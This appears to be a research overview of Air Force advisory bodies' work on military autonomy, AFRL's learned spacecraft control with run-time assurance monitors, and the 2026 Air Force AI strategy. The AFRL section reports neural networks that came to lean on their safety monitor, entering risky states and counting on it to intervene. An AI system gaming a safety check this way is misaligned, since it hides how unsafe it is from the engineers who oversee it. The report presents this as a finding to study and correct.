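For fiscal 2025 the Board planned a study of how to command forces in space. The draft terms of reference, *Space Domain Battle Management* (Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, 2024), include finding ways of "providing automation support to action selection", or helping commanders choose what to do, but don't mention AI. The panel was due to brief the Secretary in April 2025, but Hegseth dismissed the members of the Pentagon's advisory committees that month, so the Board may never have voted on the results.

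### Reviews of the Air Force Research Laboratory

In the Board's reviews of AFRL, unlike in its studies, panels judge the quality of research in progress. Under the Board's 2014 bylaws, panels typically carry out five reviews a year. They review about half of each technical directorate's work every other year, so the Board covers nearly the whole portfolio every four years. The parent committee votes on the results, usually in winter, and the results go to the directorate, AFRL and Air Force headquarters.

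The reviews last a week. Panels assess the science, the people doing it, strategy, resources and facilities, according to the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board's website. AFOSR, the laboratory's office for basic research, posted a timetable for its March 2016 review with 19 hours of sessions over four days. Only government civilians and military personnel could attend. A panel on that schedule could spot a weak program or a missing skill, but could hardly check the experiments.

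The Board has since moved to reviews that cut across the laboratory by mission. The fiscal 2024 terms of reference in its *Science & Technology Review* set out three such reviews, on directed-energy weapons, the electromagnetic spectrum and collaborative combat aircraft. The aircraft review explicitly included autonomy. Its panel was to find gaps in AFRL's work that mattered for near-term delivery and identify research on other aircraft that the laboratory could redirect. The Air Force then planned to build at least 1,000 collaborative combat aircraft, with the first in service in 2028.

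This review could have been the Board's best-informed look at military autonomy, since the panel had access to the researchers and to a program with a deadline. The review's terms called for a briefing and a report to the Secretary. Neither appears to be public, so outsiders know the Board's questions about AFRL's autonomy research but not its conclusions.

### Learned control and run-time assurance at AFRL

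In *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, a 2025 AFRL paper, Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues described a three-year effort to let neural networks steer satellites during inspections of other spacecraft. The networks learned by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions in a simulation and receives rewards for good results. A run-time assurance system checked each command and changed it when necessary to keep the satellite safe. It enforced 14 constraints at once, including limits on motion, power and temperature.

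For many of these constraints the team used control barrier functions, which limit how quickly a system may approach a boundary. In the altitude example, the rule might limit the aircraft's descent each second to one-fifth of its height above the 300-meter limit. It could descend at up to 60 meters per second at 600 meters, at up to 30 meters per second at 450 meters, and not at all at 300 meters. The monitor slows only descents that exceed these rates. It starts to intervene at a higher altitude than a simple switch would, but the learned software keeps flying the aircraft. The team kept a switch for constraints that don't fit this form, such as fuel use.

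The experiments also showed that networks trained with the monitor active could come to depend on it, entering risky situations and relying on it to intervene. Penalizing each intervention during training discouraged this. Engineers who add run-time assurance therefore also need to test the software with the monitor turned off, to learn how much of the safety comes from the software and how much from the monitor.

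Results on groups of satellites support the 2020 panel's concern about large teams. In simulations with three inspecting satellites, collisions were practically certain when two waypoints were less than 250 meters apart and the satellites' paths were likely to cross. Work on learning during operation had also advanced since 2020. One method adjusted its control in real time and clearly outperformed a baseline at herding an evasive target, but someone would still have to certify a system that changes as it runs.

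Hobbs and colleagues tested all this in simulation and in the laboratory, partly with small drones standing in for satellites. They had designed an interface that let an operator set limits and override the network, but put off testing how well it worked.

In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) announced that a neural network had controlled which way a CubeSat, a small standardized satellite, pointed in orbit. *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026) reports that the network completed its task within one orbit without human help. The satellite also carried guardrails, which step in near a safety limit, and a watchdog, which detects situations that engineers have not verified.

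Both safeguards ran in "shadow mode", so engineers could see how they would have responded but the safeguards did not control the satellite. The flight showed that a network trained on the ground can steer a real spacecraft. It did not test whether run-time assurance can take over from such a network in orbit, and the announcement gives no figures for how often the safeguards would have stepped in or been right to do so.

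## Other advisers' reports and the Board's effect on Air Force AI policy

The Defense Science Board and the Air Force's Chief Scientist also advised the Pentagon on autonomy. They worked on many of the same questions as the Scientific Advisory Board and often gave similar answers. Their reports help in judging whether the Board's advice was sound, but they also make its influence harder to trace, because an Air Force policy that matches the Board's advice usually matches theirs too.

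### The Defense Science Board

The Defense Science Board was a federal advisory committee for the whole Pentagon until 2026, when the Pentagon merged it into a new Science, Technology, and Innovation Board. The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, had asked the Defense Science Board for two studies of autonomy.

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) drew on research, the services' plans and 24 briefings, six of them from defense contractors. Its terms of reference asked for opportunities for "more aggressive application" of autonomy, and it concluded that the military was using too little autonomy. Even proven functions, such as automatic takeoff and landing, were missing from some aircraft. The report blamed poor design, rushed deployment and operators' doubts that the systems would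 work as intended. Operators had some reason for doubt, because the services had sent autonomous systems to war without formal testing, and troops often learned to use them in combat.

The task force also told the Pentagon to stop ranking systems by "levels of autonomy". An aircraft that navigates by itself while a person picks its targets can be at several levels at once. The five categories in the Board's 1996 study partly avoid this problem because they apply to tasks, not whole aircraft. Rankings also draw attention to the machine and away from how it works with people. The task force instead wanted designers to set out which person or machine makes each decision, how that changes during a mission, and the trade-offs in their designs. For example, software that finds the best route in expected conditions may fail badly in unexpected ones.

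The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) had more than 50 members, who heard from military leaders, researchers and companies such as IBM. They made trust central to the report and argued that trust in a system should match what the system can do. Operators therefore need to see when a machine is outside the conditions it was designed for, and be able to stop it. For systems that learn, the study suggested giving operators the machine's training history, like a colleague's service record.

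The study found the Pentagon's test methods inadequate for software that learns. It proposed running thousands of simulated cases, measuring the results statistically, and then checking extreme cases in live tests. It also criticized the strict separation between developmental and operational testing, which conflicts with the commercial practice of releasing software in small steps and testing each one. Logistics software would be a good place to start, because experts can easily judge whether a supply plan is good.

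Another proposal was to run a simulator on the robot to check each command against a set of rules before the robot carries it out. This is similar to the run-time assurance that the Board recommended in 2020, but the check is only as reliable as the simulator's predictions.

The 2016 recommendations name the office that should act, and some include a cost. One, estimated at $25 million a year, was for an AFRL office to produce a new air attack plan within an hour of choosing targets, when the main planning step alone took 12 hours. Anyone can later check whether the office did this, but the Board's public abstracts of 2020 and 2022 are too general to check in the same way.

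### The Chief Scientist and *Autonomous Horizons*

The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist is part of the organization it advises. Mica Endsley wrote the first volume of the office's *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), which carries a notice that its views are not necessarily official policy. Endsley proposed "flexible autonomy", in which people and machines pass tasks back and forth during a mission while a person keeps ultimate control. Shortly before the report came out, Endsley told reporters there were "no plans" to remove people from the release of weapons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

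Greg Zacharias, the next Chief Scientist, illustrated the problem of teaming with a calculation in *Autonomous Horizons*, a 2016 presentation. In his example, a person is right 90 percent of the time and a machine 85 percent. If they judge a situation separately and the team fails only when both are wrong, the team is right 98.5 percent of the time (1 − 0.10 × 0.15). If the person works from the machine's output, so that both have to be right, the figure falls to 76.5 percent (0.90 × 0.85), worse than either would do alone.

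The calculation shows why adding a person does not automatically make a system more reliable. The higher figure is optimistic because it depends on the person and the machine making unrelated mistakes, when both may be using the same faulty sensor data. It also depends on the team being able to tell which of them is right when they disagree.

Zacharias covered the development, fielding and training of autonomous systems in a second volume, published in 2019. The National Academies' 2023 report on testing AI-enabled systems came from their Air Force Studies Board, which is separate from the Scientific Advisory Board despite the similar name.

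### Where the advisers agree and differ

The Board, the Defense Science Board and the Chief Scientists agreed that conventional testing cannot cover everything an autonomous system might do. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Werner Dahm, as Chief Scientist, had already said that nobody could yet verify and validate highly autonomous systems, and had called this problem the top priority for any extra research money. The advisers also broadly agreed that designers should plan for people and machines to work as a team, and that operators' trust in a system should depend on how reliable it really is.

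The two boards differed more in emphasis than in substance. The Defense Science Board worried that the Pentagon would adopt autonomy too slowly, while the Scientific Advisory Board's 2020 panel concentrated on how autonomous systems go wrong. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions their sponsors asked.

Advisers disagreed more sharply about machines that keep learning after the military starts using them. The Defense Science Board thought a machine might go on learning during a mission if people set the bounds and only people could change its rules of engagement. Wojton and Porter were much more doubtful in their briefing to the Scientific Advisory Board's 2020 panel.

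AFRL was exploring another approach, licensing autonomous software somewhat as the Air Force licenses pilots. The comparison is appealing because pilots also keep learning after the test. But examiners can assume that a pilot who handles a few emergencies well will handle similar ones sensibly, whereas software can pass the same test for the wrong reason, like the vehicle in Wojton and Porter's example that seemed to recognize the edge of the road.

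### Shared members and briefers

Several of the same people worked on these reports. Zacharias was on the Board's 2003 panel on mission management and briefed the Defense Science Board's first task force on the Board's behalf. He was also a member of the Defense Science Board's 2016 study and served as Chief Scientist from 2015 to 2018. His briefing, listed as "USAF SAB Outbrief and Perspective on Autonomy", probably covered the Board's 2010 study of remotely piloted aircraft.

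Dahm briefed the same task force for the Air Force and later chaired the Board. The task force's bibliography includes *Technology Horizons*, the 2010 forecast that Dahm's office produced. The 2016 study cites research by Endsley, who was also on the 2003 panel. Six of the 14 members and senior advisers on the 2012 task force worked on the 2016 study, including both co-chairs.

The agreement among the reports is only partly independent confirmation, because panels that hear the same briefers and share some of the same experts are likely to reach the same conclusions whether or not they are right. This overlap is hard to avoid, since few people know both the technology and the military programs.

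Some of the shared conclusions do not depend on how many advisers agree with them. Anyone can check the arithmetic showing that there are more combinations of failures than any test program can cover. Operational data can also contradict the experts, which another panel probably won't do. One source of such data is a system that takes over an F-16 when it is about to hit the ground. By November 2015 it had saved two pilots, and AFRL was starting a four-year study of how pilots' trust in it changed with experience.

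### Grading the evidence for influence

Evidence that the Board influenced policy can take four forms, from strongest to weakest:

- Citation: a policy names one of the Board's studies as a source.
- Acceptance: an official accepts a recommendation and describes what the Air Force is doing about it.
- People: someone who worked on a study later holds a post with the power to act on it.
- Resemblance: a policy matches the advice, with no other known connection.

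Even a citation does not prove that the Air Force would have acted differently without the study. Officials sometimes cite advice because it supports what they already planned to do.

The Defense Science Board (DSB) did well by these standards. In *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems*, written for a House subcommittee, Zacharias (2015) responded to each of the DSB's six recommendations from 2012. The strongest case was research, where the Pentagon's autonomy roadmap used four areas based on the DSB's list, and AFRL had coordinated its own 2013 autonomy strategy with the other services and the Pentagon.

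The other responses show that an official can accept advice without necessarily following it closely. Zacharias testified that AFRL embraced the Defense Science Board's framework for designing autonomous systems, but acknowledged that Air Force researchers did not necessarily use its structure or terms. He declined to comment on two recommendations because other organizations were responsible for them.

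The House Armed Services Committee's *Advancing the Science and Acceptance of Autonomy for Future Defense Systems* (2016) contains the transcript of the hearing and later written answers. In it, Zacharias wrote that Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, had credited two efforts, one of them the Defense Science Board's summer study, with the main idea behind the Pentagon's new technology strategy, which was to have people and machines work and fight together.

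Zacharias did not mention the Scientific Advisory Board in his prepared testimony. He mentioned it once at the hearing, saying that its 2015 study of vulnerabilities in embedded systems (computers built into other equipment) would clearly affect autonomous systems. In the written answers, he noted that the Board had given positive feedback on a mathematics institute that AFRL supported. Neither remark is evidence that the Air Force adopted the Board's advice on autonomy.

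This is weak evidence against the Board's influence, though, because the subcommittee had asked about the Defense Science Board's report. The Board may also have gone uncredited in one part of the testimony. Responding to a recommendation on lessons from recent wars, Zacharias described AFRL's work on the shortcomings of the Predator and Reaper control stations. The Board's 2003 panel, which included Zacharias, had urged the Air Force to redesign its control stations nine years before the Defense Science Board's report.

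Ideas can also reach policy before they are published. Zacharias testified in November 2015 that a Pentagon working group on testing had adopted a "continuous/life cycle approach", following the Defense Science Board's second study, which did not come out until June 2016. Zacharias was a member of that study, and AFRL staff helped lead most of the Pentagon's working groups on autonomy. The Scientific Advisory Board's advice could have spread in the same way, through Endsley, Zacharias and Dahm, without a public record. But their membership shows only that they had the opportunity, and Zacharias attributed the first volume of *Autonomous Horizons* to a 2014 wargame, not to the Board.

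### The 2026 AI strategy

The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), which the department cleared for publication that April, cites White House and Pentagon strategies as its basis and does not mention the Board. The Board most likely had no working members when the department issued the strategy, so it probably could not comment on the final draft.

That leaves resemblance. The table compares the strategy with the Board's recommendations of 2020 and 2022, as their abstracts give them.

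| The Board's recommendation | Closest match in the strategy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous development and testing | Continuous testing, with frequent software updates | Close |
| Shared infrastructure for AI | Common systems for building, testing and deploying models | Close |
| A workforce able to use AI responsibly | AI training for all personnel | Partial |
| Joint design and training of human-machine teams | Human-machine teaming suited to each unit's work | Partial |
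| Records of where data came from | High-quality, well-governed data | Partial |
| Run-time assurance | "Robust fallback mechanisms" to keep missions going | Partial |
| Bounded delegation, with records like a flight recorder's | None | None |

The strategy closely matches the Board's advice on points that almost any large organization would put in an AI strategy. These could just as easily have come from the Defense Science Board or from commercial practice. The Board's more distinctive advice would be better evidence of its influence, but it is mostly missing from the strategy. Even the strategy's fallback mechanisms are meant to let a mission continue, whereas run-time assurance may abort a mission to keep an aircraft safe.

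The department released a separate data strategy at the same time. One of its three pillars is better trust in data, according to ExecutiveGov's *Air Force Unveils AI, Data Strategies*. That is a little closer to the Board's advice on tracking where data came from.

The AI strategy also gives speed more priority in testing than the Board did. Testers are to gather "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision, not an exhaustive checklist that delays deployment." They should still assess safety continuously and demand more evidence for riskier missions. But the department will challenge any testing requirement that is not in law and does not directly help its forces. The department's internal Data and AI Board is to change from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal".

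The strategy does not define sufficient evidence, and the amount of testing a program needs depends heavily on that definition. If a failure rate below one in 100 were good enough, a program could stop after 299 trials without a failure, compared with the 2,995 that the same calculation gave for a rate below one in 1,000. The lower standard might be fine for software that schedules maintenance, where someone can correct a mistake the next day, but it would be a poor one for software that helps choose targets.

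The strategy calls for teaming that "augments warfighter decision-making", which is close to the premise of the Board's 2022 study. But it does not reserve lethal decisions for people or limit what commanders may delegate, and one of its aims is to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it. Other rules may fill this gap. According to the Defense Science Board, the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required appropriate human judgment over the use of force but did not ban such weapons.

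The strategy does not use the phrase "responsible AI." Its main test is whether a use of AI is lawful, and the department will favor companies that let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Staff are also supposed to learn about the risks of unintended bias. The Board's 2022 recommendations asked for more than legality, since an attack can be lawful even if there is no record of why the software suggested it. The department intends to write a separate implementation plan, which could add such requirements.

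### The Board's own account of its influence

The Board said its 1996 study helped prompt an experimental uncrewed combat aircraft, but its later panels still found the control stations poorly designed. Even by the Board's own account, the Air Force was more willing to build new aircraft than to fix how people controlled them.

That pattern gives some reason to doubt that the Board has generally had a strong influence on policy. The Air Force may have followed the Board's advice most readily when it already wanted to do what the Board recommended. The Secretary also chooses the Board's questions, so later policy may match the advice simply because both came from the same plans.

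The Air Force's internal list of its responses to the Board's recommendations would help show whether the Board influenced its AI policy, and the Pentagon's 2025 review of advisory committees should have produced a second record. Requesting both under the Freedom of Information Act would be the most direct way to find out which recommendations the Air Force accepted. Researchers would then have to compare the dates of the recommendations with budgets and program plans to see whether the Air Force changed course after the advice or had already decided to do so.
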